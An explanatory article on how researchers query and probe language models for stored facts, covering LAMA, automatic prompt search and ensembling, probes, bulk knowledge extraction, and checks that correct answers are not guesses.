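# Querying and Probing Language Models for Stored Knowledge: Methods and Their Reliability

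## What it means to query a language model for stored knowledge

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. It learns to do this from a large body of text. Because that text contains many facts, a trained model can often complete a sentence such as "Dante was born in _" without consulting an outside source. Researchers describe such facts as stored in the model. Since about 2019 they have developed several methods for retrieving these facts. They have also developed ways to check those methods, because a model can answer correctly by luck or answer incorrectly about a fact it does store.

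### What the model computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models, among them the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, work from left to right: from the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_t p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

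and to write an answer the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

Masked models are an older family. The best known, BERT (2018), predicts a word missing from anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides of the gap. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, point out that BERT is not strictly a language model, because it does not directly define a probability for a text as a whole, though it is still called one. A masked model can fill the gap in "_ released the DirectX" directly, whereas a left-to-right model would have to fill it before reaching the word "DirectX". Using Bayes' theorem to work backwards from the later words is not tractable, so Jiang and colleagues used only masked models. With left-to-right models, experimenters put the gap at the end or ask an ordinary question.

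Whatever a model has learned lies in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that afterwards stay fixed. BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, has 340 million of them. The parameters form layers, and a text passes through the layers in order. At each layer the model computes a hidden state for every token: a long list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer adds something to the hidden states it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

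$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part (Attn) mainly carries information from one token position to another. The MLP, a small network, transforms the information at each position separately, and experiments link it to the retrieval of facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token, adds a list of constants $b$, and converts the resulting scores into token probabilities that sum to one: $p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. A user sees only the output of this final step.

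### Why a fact cannot be looked up

A knowledge base such as Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, holds fact triples: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). Someone who wants the birthplace writes a query in a formal language called SPARQL:

`SELECT ?y WHERE {wd:Q76 wdt:P19 ?y}`

Q76 is Wikidata's code for Obama, and P19 is its code for place of birth. The database searches for triples that match the pattern and returns the object, or nothing if none match.

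Jiang and colleagues set this query beside "Barack Obama was born in _". That sentence is a prompt, meaning the text an experimenter gives a model to draw out an answer, and more exactly a fill-in-the-blank prompt. The model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary $V$, and the experimenter takes the highest:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y'\in V}P(y'\mid x,t_r),$$

where $x$ is the subject and $t_r$ is the wording chosen for the relation $r$. If $\hat{y}$ matches the object in the triple, the model counts as knowing the fact.

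This calculation always produces a word. A model ranks its whole vocabulary even if its training text never mentioned the person in the prompt, so it never returns an empty result as a database does when it lacks a fact. A prompt's wording also specifies the question less precisely than a database's relation code does. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave BERT-large the prompt "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in _", and the five most probable words were Manila, Philippines, February, December and Argentina. The recorded answer is Philippines, so Manila is marked wrong, although Manila is in the Philippines and a month would also be a grammatical answer.

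A model may also have learned Obama's birthplace from a sentence structured differently from the prompt, such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", so one prompt can fail where another would succeed. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the score from any set of prompts as a lower bound on what the model knows. This assumes that the correct answers are not guesses.

Researchers also cannot read a fact directly from a model's parameters, as they could read "Honolulu" from a row in a database. They can find MLP layers where an intervention changes the answer to a factual question, but this shows only roughly where the fact matters. Transformers can represent the same information redundantly in many components, and Barez and colleagues caution that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

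### Prompts, probes and bulk generation

Petroni and colleagues used the most direct method, one prompt per fact, and published their prompts as a test set called LAMA. Jiang and colleagues also prompted for facts, but used software to search for better wordings. A prompted answer is close to what a user of the model would get, but it depends on the prompt's wording, and prompting covers only the questions an experimenter thought to ask.

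A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays unchanged. To probe for facts, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, where possible a mistake that the model itself generated. It runs each question and answer through the model together, records the last token's hidden state at every layer, and trains a separate logistic regression for each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It selects the layer whose probe does best on development questions, then reports the average probability that this probe assigns to the correct answers on the test questions, regardless of which answers the model would have given.

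The main checks on probes come from work on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover a word's part of speech and the word it attaches to in the sentence. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also probed for parts of speech. Neither paper prompted a model for facts. Both address the concern that a probe learns from labelled examples, and a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, so that high accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, whose random labels it can only memorize. Voita and Titov measure how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy.

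Both checks carry over to facts because the problem does. A probe for correct answers could pick up, say, that famous cities are right more often than obscure ones, and score well without reading anybody's birthplace from the hidden states. (The word "probe" has a looser use as well: Petroni and colleagues call LAMA a probe, although it consists of prompts.)

Bulk generation doesn't need a list of questions. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used it to collect commonsense knowledge, which few people bother to write down. They gave GPT-3, a left-to-right model from OpenAI, some examples by human writers and had it generate more statements like them, for example that X learns to type fast, so X needed to have taken typing lessons. They then trained a second model, the critic, on human judgements of such statements and used it to remove those it classed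 as wrong.

Later projects apply the same idea to encyclopedic facts. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a crawl that starts from a single entity, queries the model for triples about it, and then does the same for each new entity among the objects. One run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, starting from the engineer Vannevar Bush, yielded 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a later collection of 38.4 million triples, which users can search in SPARQL. The crawl that built it also merges different names for one entity and separates entities that share a name.

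The formal query for Obama's birthplace is therefore possible, but it searches a written copy of the model's earlier answers, including any errors. The copy also depends on the prompts used to collect those answers. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the crawl, therefore describes the result as a lower bound.

### Four meanings of "the model knows it"

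Jiang and colleagues used three prompts to query BERT for the fact that Microsoft developed DirectX, a set of programming tools used mostly for games. The percentages below are converted from the log probabilities they printed, assuming these are natural logarithms.

| Prompt | Five most probable words |
|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by _" | Intel 35%, Microsoft 11%, IBM 6%, Google 3%, Nokia 3% |
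| "_ released the DirectX" | Microsoft 17%, They 9%, It 6%, Sega 5%, Sony 4% |
| "DirectX is created by _" | Microsoft 11%, Intel 10%, default 5%, Apple 3%, Google 3% |

Under the usual standard, which Petroni and colleagues set, the model's top answer must be right. By that standard, BERT fails on "developed by" and passes on the other two wordings. It passes narrowly on "created by" because the probability of Intel falls from 35 percent under "developed by" to 10 percent, while the probability of Microsoft stays at about 11 percent.

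Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask instead whether the right answer outranks wrong ones. They form every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$, and take the share of pairs in which the correct one scores higher:

$$K_q=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

With Intel, IBM, Google and Nokia as the wrong answers, Microsoft scores higher in three of the four comparisons under "developed by" and in all four under each of the other two wordings, where it ranks first. BERT averages 11/12, or about 0.92, across the three wordings, so a near miss lowers the result only slightly. The score $S$ can be a token probability or the output of a probe, which lets an experimenter measure both on one scale.

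Under a looser standard, the model has to produce the fact in response to at least one prompt. Jiang and colleagues report a score of this kind, called Oracle, and BERT meets the standard in this example. The standard fits the idea of a lower bound, but each additional prompt makes it easier to meet, and they used 40 prompts per relation. A prompt that made the model favour "Microsoft" for any product would also earn it credit for DirectX.

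By the strictest standard, a model knows a fact only if every reasonable prompt for it succeeds, and BERT does not know who developed DirectX. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "knows" for this case. Its test has four questions per fact, two wordings in each direction, and the model must answer each one correctly more than half the time. A model that can name the club where Oasis played its first gig must also name Oasis when given the club. The paper uses a separate word, "encoded", for a fact that the model can reproduce in at least one favorable context.

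How strict the "every reasonable prompt" standard is depends on which prompts count as reasonable. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example, in which a model may complete "The capital of Germany is _" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called _" with Hamburg. Few people would say without qualification that such a model knows the capital. Fierro and colleagues observe that most work on stored knowledge loosely follows a philosophical definition of knowledge as true belief, but omits its requirement that beliefs cohere. They ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. None of the four standards above tests for this coherence. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions of knowledge.

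Researchers probably don't need to settle on one meaning, as long as they state which one they are using when they make a claim about a model. Anyone who will rely on a model's answers should care about the strictest meaning, since users word their questions as they please. If the concern is instead that a model could reveal sensitive information, what matters is whether any prompt can extract it.

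### Which route for which purpose

The choice also depends on how much of the model an experimenter can reach.

| Purpose | Route | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| See whether users will get a given fact | Prompts in several wordings | Text |
| See how close the right answer comes to its rivals | Prompts, with a score for each candidate answer | Token probabilities |
| See whether hidden states carry information that the answers lack | A probe, compared with scores from the output | Hidden states and token probabilities |
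| Survey what a model holds without a fixed list of questions | Bulk generation and filtering | Text |

Many companies provide only text output from their strongest models and keep the parameters and training data closed. Calderon and colleagues therefore built their test on text alone. They sample eight responses to each question and grade the question by the share that are correct. West and colleagues could not access GPT-3's full probability distribution, and their method also needs only samples.

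Token probabilities show more than generated text, because an experimenter can use them to score an answer that the model has never produced. The score of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Gekhman and colleagues note that picking the most probable token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher overall probability. Comparing the scores of whole answers guards against this.

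Reading hidden states requires a copy of the model, which in practice means a model whose developer has published the parameters. Gekhman and colleagues used three such models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. A probe also needs examples of answers already labelled as correct or incorrect. It detects information present in the hidden states, but later layers may never use that information. Barez and colleagues therefore advise following a successful probe with an experiment that alters the hidden state and checks whether the model's output changes.

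## Writing, finding and combining fill-in-the-blank prompts

Anyone who queries a model with prompts has to choose how to word them. Nearly all of the early work on this used BERT and similar masked models, whereas current tests mostly ask chat models direct questions. These tests still face the problems that the early work had with wording and with judging what a correct answer proves.

### The LAMA test

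Petroni and colleagues assembled LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis, from four existing collections.

| Collection | What they took from it | Facts | BERT-large correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Birthplaces, birth dates and places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | 41 Wikidata relations, at most 1,000 facts each | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | 16 commonsense relations, such as what a thing is used for | 11,458 | 19.2% |
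| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 305 | 17.4% |

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses one handwritten template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and fills in the subject of each fact. For ConceptNet, it takes a sentence that already contains both subject and object and blanks out the object. The SQuAD questions were rewritten by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by _".

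They also restricted every object to a single token, because generating longer answers involves extra settings that would have affected the scores. All six models in the study ranked the same list of about 21,000 tokens. Otherwise ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, would have had to pick the right word from some 800,000 candidates and BERT from only 30,000. The score is the share of facts for which the right object ranks first, calculated for each relation and then averaged over the relations.

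BERT-large did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", with 74.5 percent correct. On relations where both sides can take many values, such as diplomatic ties between countries, it got 24.3 percent. For comparison, Petroni and colleagues took a program that extracts fact triples from text and gave it the Wikipedia sentences that state the facts. Even with generous help in matching names, the program scored 33.8 percent on T-REx, barely above BERT-large's overall score without any such text. The right object was among BERT's ten most probable words about 60 percent of the time, so many of the failures were near misses that a change of wording might fix.

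### Finding prompts automatically

Jiang and colleagues searched for such changes. They kept T-REx as their main test and collected subject-object pairs from Wikidata for training, about 950 per relation on average, none of which were in the test set.

Their main source of new prompts was Wikipedia. A sentence that names both the subject and the object of a fact probably says how they are related, so for each relation they gathered all the sentences containing both members of a pair. They then cut prompts out of these sentences in two ways:

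- **Middle words.** The software keeps the words between the two names. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y".
- **Dependency path.** In "The capital of France is Paris", only the word "is" stands between the names, and "x is y" would be useless. A parser, which is a program that works out how the words of a sentence depend on each other, finds the shortest chain of grammatical links from France to Paris. It runs through "of", "capital" and "is". The prompt covers everything from the leftmost word of the chain to the rightmost, giving "capital of x is y".

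They discarded prompts longer than ten words and prompts made up only of punctuation and very common words, then kept the 40 most frequent for each relation. Some of the remaining prompts don't express the relation at all. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, give the example of "x to meet y", which the software had mined for the relation between a person and their place of work.

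Paraphrasing stays closer to a prompt that someone has already written or mined. Jiang and colleagues used back-translation: a translation program turned the prompt into German in seven ways and turned each German version back into English in seven ways, for 49 candidates. They ranked these by the probability of the round trip,

$$P_{\text{forward}}(\bar t\mid\hat t)\cdot P_{\text{backward}}(t\mid\bar t),$$

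where $\hat t$ is the original prompt, $\bar t$ the German version and $t$ the result, and again kept 40. A prompt such as "x shares a border with y" might come back as "x has a common border with y" or "x adjoins y".

### Choosing and combining them

The training pairs show which of these prompts work. The accuracy of prompt $t_{r,i}$ for relation $r$ is

$$A(t_{r,i})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{\langle x,y\rangle\in\mathcal R}\mathbb 1\Big[y=\arg\max_{y'}P(y'\mid x,t_{r,i})\Big],$$

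where $\mathcal R$ is the set of training pairs and the bracket counts as 1 if the model's top answer is right and 0 otherwise. The simplest method is to use the most accurate prompt and ignore the rest.

But the training text may have described one product as "developed by" its maker and another as "released by" it, in which case no single prompt suits both. Jiang and colleagues therefore also combined the $K$ most accurate prompts by averaging the log probabilities that each gives to a candidate answer $y$:

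$$s(y\mid x,r)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log P(y\mid x,t_{r,i}),\qquad P(y\mid x,r)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(s(\cdot\mid x,r)\big)_y.$$

Their most elaborate method replaces the equal shares with learned weights over all $T$ prompts for the relation:

$$s(y\mid x,r)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_{r,i}\,\log P(y\mid x,t_{r,i}),\qquad w_r=\mathrm{softmax}(\theta_r).$$

Here $\theta_r$ is a list of $T$ numbers, which the softmax turns into positive weights that sum to one. Training adjusts these numbers to maximize the probability of the correct objects in the training pairs. BERT's parameters stay fixed, so the method learns only about 40 numbers per relation.

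The DirectX example shows what averaging does. These are the log probabilities for the two leading candidates:

| Answer | "DirectX is developed by _" | "_ released the DirectX" | "DirectX is created by _" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −2.21 | −1.77 | −2.23 | −2.07 |
| Intel | −1.06 | −3.19 or lower | −2.30 | −2.18 or lower |

Jiang and colleagues printed only the top five answers for each prompt. Intel is not among the five for the mined prompt, "released the DirectX", so its score there can be no higher than the −3.19 of the fifth answer, Sony. Microsoft therefore beats Intel by at least 1.42 under that prompt, and it also leads by 0.07 under the paraphrase. These leads add up to more than Intel's 1.15 lead under the hand-written prompt, so Microsoft has the higher average. Every word other than these two has a much lower average.

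Averaging the probabilities themselves would have produced the wrong answer, Intel. Microsoft's three probabilities, 11, 17 and 11 percent, average about 13 percent. Intel's would average about 15 percent even if its probabilities were 35 and 10 percent with the other two prompts and zero with the mined prompt. The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so averaging logarithms puts an answer at a large disadvantage if it is very unlikely under even one prompt. Averaging logarithms did better than averaging probabilities when Jiang and colleagues compared them on T-REx.

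### What better prompts recovered

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Average of the top three or five prompts | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| Learned weights | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Any prompt may succeed | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Always giving a relation's most common object would score 22.0 percent, and the improvements are larger relative to that baseline than to zero. However, Jiang and colleagues tried four pools of prompts (mined or paraphrased, with and without the hand-written ones). Each figure below the first row is for the pool that did best on the test facts, which makes the methods look slightly better than they are.

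Some of the gains came from changing a single word. Changing "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points for the position an athlete plays. Changing "x was created in y" to "x was made in y" added 10.8 points for country of origin. These changes barely alter the meaning, and Jiang and colleagues took their effect as a sign that models were still brittle.

The largest gain was for religion, where the mined prompt "x who converted to y" beat the hand-written "x is affiliated with the y religion" by 60 points. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, noticed that the answer key lists religions as nouns, such as Christianity, while the hand-written prompt calls for an adjective, such as Christian. In many of these cases, BERT may well have had the right religion but been marked wrong for giving the adjective.

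Learned weights can also be high for prompts that few people would think to write. For religion, the prompt "y tirthankara x" received 19 percent of the weight. A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the phrase makes little sense for any other faith.

The weights carried over fairly well to other models. BERT-base did slightly better with weights learned on BERT-large (40.1 percent) than with its own (39.6). BERT-large dropped from 43.9 to 42.2 percent with weights from BERT-base. ERNIE, which is similar in size to BERT-base but has added information about named entities, dropped further, from 43.8 to 40.5 percent, with BERT's weights. Jiang and colleagues published their prompts as LPAQA, the LM Prompt And Query Archive, and these results suggest that such an archive is useful for models other than the one it was built with, at least closely related ones.

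Prompt wording also affected how models compared. ERNIE led BERT-base by one point with hand-written prompts and by 4.2 points when each model had its own learned prompt weights. Someone comparing the two with a single set of prompts could easily have judged them equal.

### Showing the relation by example

Adolphs and colleagues soon matched these results with less computation. They kept the hand-written templates and put completed examples of the same relation before the question, as in "Ronaldo plays for Portugal. Neuer plays for _". The example shows that the blank calls for a national team. Without it, Bayern Munich would be as good an answer as Germany. Ten examples, chosen because their subjects resembled the one in question, raised BERT-large to 44.8 percent on T-REx. The weighted ensemble had reached 43.9 percent, but it ran the model on up to 40 prompts per fact instead of one.

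Ambiguous relations gained most from the examples. For "Rodmarton is a _", BERT-large's top prediction was "farmer", with a probability of 3.9 percent. Rodmarton is an English village, and when the sentence "Nantmor is a village" came first, BERT-large gave "village" a probability of 75.5 percent. BERT could have copied the answer from that example, but an unrelated example about an airport also brought "town" and "village" to the top. On Google-RE, however, the ten examples lowered the score from 10.5 to 7.0 percent. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been predicting birthplaces from the sound of people's names, and that the examples interfered with this.

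*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) prompts the model with many subject-object pairs instead of a sentence, so the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. This method drew out significantly more facts than prompts that name the relation, and it doesn't require writing a prompt for each relation and model.

### The lower-bound argument and the any-prompt score

If a better prompt can raise BERT-large's accuracy from 32 to 39 percent, the lower figure underestimated what the model had stored. Petroni and colleagues had anticipated this, and compared their hand-written templates to queries on a database that stores a relation as "works-For". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back, even though the facts are there.

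The argument can be put more exactly. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model has stored and $F(t)$ the set it answers correctly with prompt $t$. If a model answers correctly only when it has stored the fact, then every $F(t)$ lies inside $K$, and so does everything the prompts recover between them:

$$|F(t_1)\cup F(t_2)\cup\dots\cup F(t_n)|\le|K|.$$

The share of facts that a model gets right with at least one prompt is a lower bound on the share it has stored. Adding prompts can raise this bound but never lower it. BERT-base got 52.6 percent of the T-REx facts right with at least one prompt, so by this reasoning it had stored at least that share.

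The any-prompt score can be high even when the answers don't depend on the subject of the question. Suppose the relation is between places and their continents, and one prompt always yields "Africa", another always "Europe", and so on for every continent. None of these answers depends on the place, but for every place one of the prompts gives the right answer, so the any-prompt score is 100 percent. The best single prompt would score only the share of places on the most common continent.

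Smaller chances of a lucky guess add up too. If each prompt has a 1 percent chance of producing the right answer for a fact the model hasn't stored, the chance that at least one of 40 independent prompts will do so is $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33 percent. Real prompts for a relation resemble each other, so their lucky hits overlap and the effect is smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller from the any-prompt score.

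There are hints of the problem in Jiang and colleagues' results. Adding dependency-path prompts to the middle-word ones raised the any-prompt score from 45.1 to 50.7 percent, but the weighted ensemble's score rose only two points. They found that optimizing prompts by gradient was unstable, so in a side experiment they refined each prompt by replacing one word at a time with the word to which BERT assigned the highest probability. This raised the any-prompt score by 2.9 points but lowered the weighted ensemble's by 0.6. They concluded that some refined prompts had overfitted to the training pairs.

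Zhao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 100 templates per relation and more recent models. Here are their figures for Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta:

| Setting | Average template | Best template for each relation | Any prompt may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 34% | 71% | 88% |
| Four examples with the same template | 73% | 77% | 86% |

The examples more than doubled the average score but slightly lowered the any-prompt score. They may have made the answers to different templates more alike, leaving fewer chances for a lucky hit. They may also have made some facts harder to elicit, since Zhao and colleagues found that about a tenth of the facts their models could produce appeared only without examples. The any-prompt score can't separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit on the facts a model contains, which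 is hard to reconcile with calling it a lower bound. Strictly, it is neither, because lucky hits can raise it and it misses facts that only untried prompts would elicit.

Repeated sampling makes this worse. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a paper on reasoning tests, shows that as the number of tries grows, the share of tasks solved at least once comes to measure only whether the chance of success is above zero. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with enough unrestricted samples it would produce any answer to any question.

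One remedy is to give the wrong answers the same advantage. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, work with multiple-choice questions and vary the wording of the answers, not of the question. When they replaced only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase, accuracy on school science questions rose by about 8 points for a model with one billion parameters and by about 14 for models with three and eight billion. The models had learned nothing in between. Their method, ParaEval, therefore scores every option $a_i$ by its own best wording,

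$$\hat s_i=\max_j\log P\big(a_i^{(j)}\mid q\big),$$

and picks the option with the highest score. The same rule applied to the three DirectX prompts would set Microsoft's best score, −1.77, against Intel's best, −1.06, and BERT would fail. This is harsh on a model that ranks Microsoft first under two prompts out of three, but it shows how lenient the any-prompt score is.

### How researchers ask for facts now

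*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a current test, includes the question, "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" The answer, University of Massachusetts Amherst, would have been far too long for LAMA. Models take the test without a search tool, because with one they would score close to 100 percent.

Test designers now put much of their effort into the questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires each question about stored facts to have a single, unambiguous answer. Wikipedia must state the answer explicitly, so that it is likely to have been in the model's training data. The answer must also be a short item such as a name or number, because a model can guess "yes" or "no". Haas and colleagues started from 4,326 questions published by OpenAI, of which 119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed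 near-duplicates and questions with disputed answers, favored questions that leading models got wrong, and kept 1,000. Scores on such a set are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate the share of all facts that a model has stored.

Another model grades the responses, which avoids the exact-match problems that lowered BERT's scores. Haas and colleagues' grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. For most quantities it accepts a range. The number of UN volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, for example, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't score by naming every plausible answer.

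BERT had to fill every gap, but a chat model can decline to answer, and the score has to take account of this. Haas and colleagues use

$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c},$$

where $a$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $c$ the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Among the 2025 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly everything and scored 55.6. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3, but it attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions and got 54.1 percent of those right, almost the same rate as Gemini. It probably skipped the harder ones. Even so, anyone who read its 19.2 percent overall accuracy as the extent of its knowledge would be counting every refusal as a missing fact.

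Researchers also ask the same question several times, because chat software usually picks tokens partly at random. Calderon and colleagues draw eight responses per question at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities without sharpening them. Their grader labels answers at the wrong level of detail separately, such as Manila when the key says the Philippines, and they exclude these and unverifiable responses from the count. Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 percent of responses. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) finds that using several responses per question also makes a test's results less noisy and helps identify questions with a wrong answer key, although its method for identifying them has a true positive rate of only about 50 percent.

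### Whether several prompts still help

For an overall score, one good wording of each question now seems to be almost enough. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,129 questions from the original OpenAI set and on paraphrases they had checked for meaning. For every model, average accuracy across the wordings was within 2.4 points of accuracy on the original wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely follow the source text with more natural ones and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests.

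The answers to individual questions are much less stable than these averages. Voting across wordings still didn't help in the results of Faghih and colleagues, although averaging had helped BERT. GPT-4.1 went from 38.3 to 38.4 percent, GPT-4o fell from 19.8 to 16.3 percent, and no model gained more than a tenth of a point.

Their vote is strict, though, because on factual questions they grade each response first and then take the most common grade. Suppose the correct answer is Microsoft, and five wordings yield Microsoft, Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Google. "Incorrect" wins by three grades to two, but Microsoft would win a vote among the answers. Jiang and colleagues pooled support for each answer, so the newer result doesn't show that this kind of pooling has stopped working. The gains Jiang and colleagues found also depended on training pairs that identified the good prompts, and on hand-written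 sentences poor enough to leave room for improvement. Faghih and colleagues do report that having a model paraphrase the question for itself recovers some answers it would otherwise miss.

According to *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the prompt that ranks first often changes with the test conditions, especially when the test is small. A prompt that gets 60 percent of 50 training pairs right has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily score below a prompt that is really worse. With 950 pairs, as in the BERT experiments, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The paper recommends choosing prompts by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each prompt's measured accuracy and so favours prompts that reliably do well.

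### Choices in practice

The first step is to specify the form of the answer. "Which country was the show made in?" makes it clear that the answer should be the Philippines rather than Manila, and takes less work than writing forty paraphrases of "was created in". For a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, a few completed examples can show the form instead, provided they don't give away the answer.

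After that, the number of wordings and samples depends mostly on the budget. Additional samples show how much a model's answers vary under one wording, while additional wordings show how much the answers depend on the wording. Each wording has to be sampled separately, so 1,000 facts with five wordings and eight samples per wording produce 40,000 responses, all of which need grading. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full test, with ten questions for each of 2,150 facts, at about $500 for a frontier model. If the goal is only to rank models, one careful wording and more facts will probably be a better use of the budget. If the results for individual facts matter, it makes sense to cut samples before wordings.

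Selecting prompts or learning weights for them is worthwhile when each relation has hundreds of spare known pairs, which must be excluded from the test. Otherwise, it is safer to weight a few sensible wordings equally and take the vote over the answers, not over their grades. The average score across wordings can then be the main result. An any-prompt score is worth reporting beside it, but only with the number of prompts and samples used, since a model that gets 40 tries per fact will look more knowledgeable than the same model with five.

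## Checking that a correct answer is not a guess or learned from the examples

The lower-bound argument assumes that a model answers correctly only when it has stored the fact. Researchers who tested this assumption on LAMA, mostly with BERT, found several other ways a model can arrive at the right word, each of which needs a different check.

### Skewed answers

Some relations in LAMA have one dominant answer. More than half of the answers in the native language relation are French. Over 70 percent of those in the musical genre relation are jazz, according to *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024), and *BEAR* (2024) reports that 72 percent of the places in the continent relation lie in Antarctica. A method that always gives a relation's most common object can therefore score 22.0 percent.

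Jiang and colleagues therefore reported two averages. The usual LAMA score is micro-averaged, so every fact in a relation counts equally. The macro average first computes the accuracy for each distinct object $o$ separately, over the set $\mathcal R_o$ of facts that have it as their answer, and then averages over the set $O$ of distinct objects:

$$A_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\frac{1}{|\mathcal R_o|}\sum_{\langle x,o\rangle\in\mathcal R_o}\mathbb 1[\hat y=o].$$

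Suppose a test asks for the native languages of ten people:

| Language | People | Correct if the answer is always "French" | Correct for a model that knows some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Spanish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dutch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Welsh | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Micro average | | 60% | 60% |
| Macro average | | 25% | 62.5% |

Always giving the most common answer scores 22.0 percent on LAMA, but only 2.2 percent when each distinct object counts equally (the macro average). BERT-base with hand-written prompts falls only from 31.1 to 22.8 percent, so most of its score doesn't come from repeating the most common answer. The gain from better prompts shrinks by a larger proportion. The weighted ensemble of Jiang and colleagues added 8.5 points to BERT-base's micro average but 3.8 to its macro average, which suggests that much of the gain was on common answers. The macro average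 is noisier, though, because an object that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 500 times.

### Guessing from names

BERT-base correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, whose surname sounds Italian. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that the correct answer was also a guess from the name, and used two filters to build LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA.

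The first filter deletes every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by _". It removed 12 percent of all facts and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. The second filter applies to people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. It gives BERT each part of the person's name in a prompt such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: _". If the correct answer to the original question is among BERT's top three words for either part, the filter deletes the fact. This filter removed more than half of the facts about native languages.

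BERT-base scored 29.2 percent on the original facts from Google-RE and T-REx together, 22.3 percent after the first filter and 20.2 percent after both. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent, so the names probably explain most of BERT's drop, rather than the remaining facts being harder.

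BERT may have stored some of the facts that the filter deletes, such as Jean Marais's native language. The filter removes these questions because a correct answer doesn't show whether BERT stored the fact or guessed it. The filters also leave the skew in place. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, calculated that the constant answer scores 23.8 percent on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, which is more than the 21.8 percent BERT-base gets with hand-written prompts.

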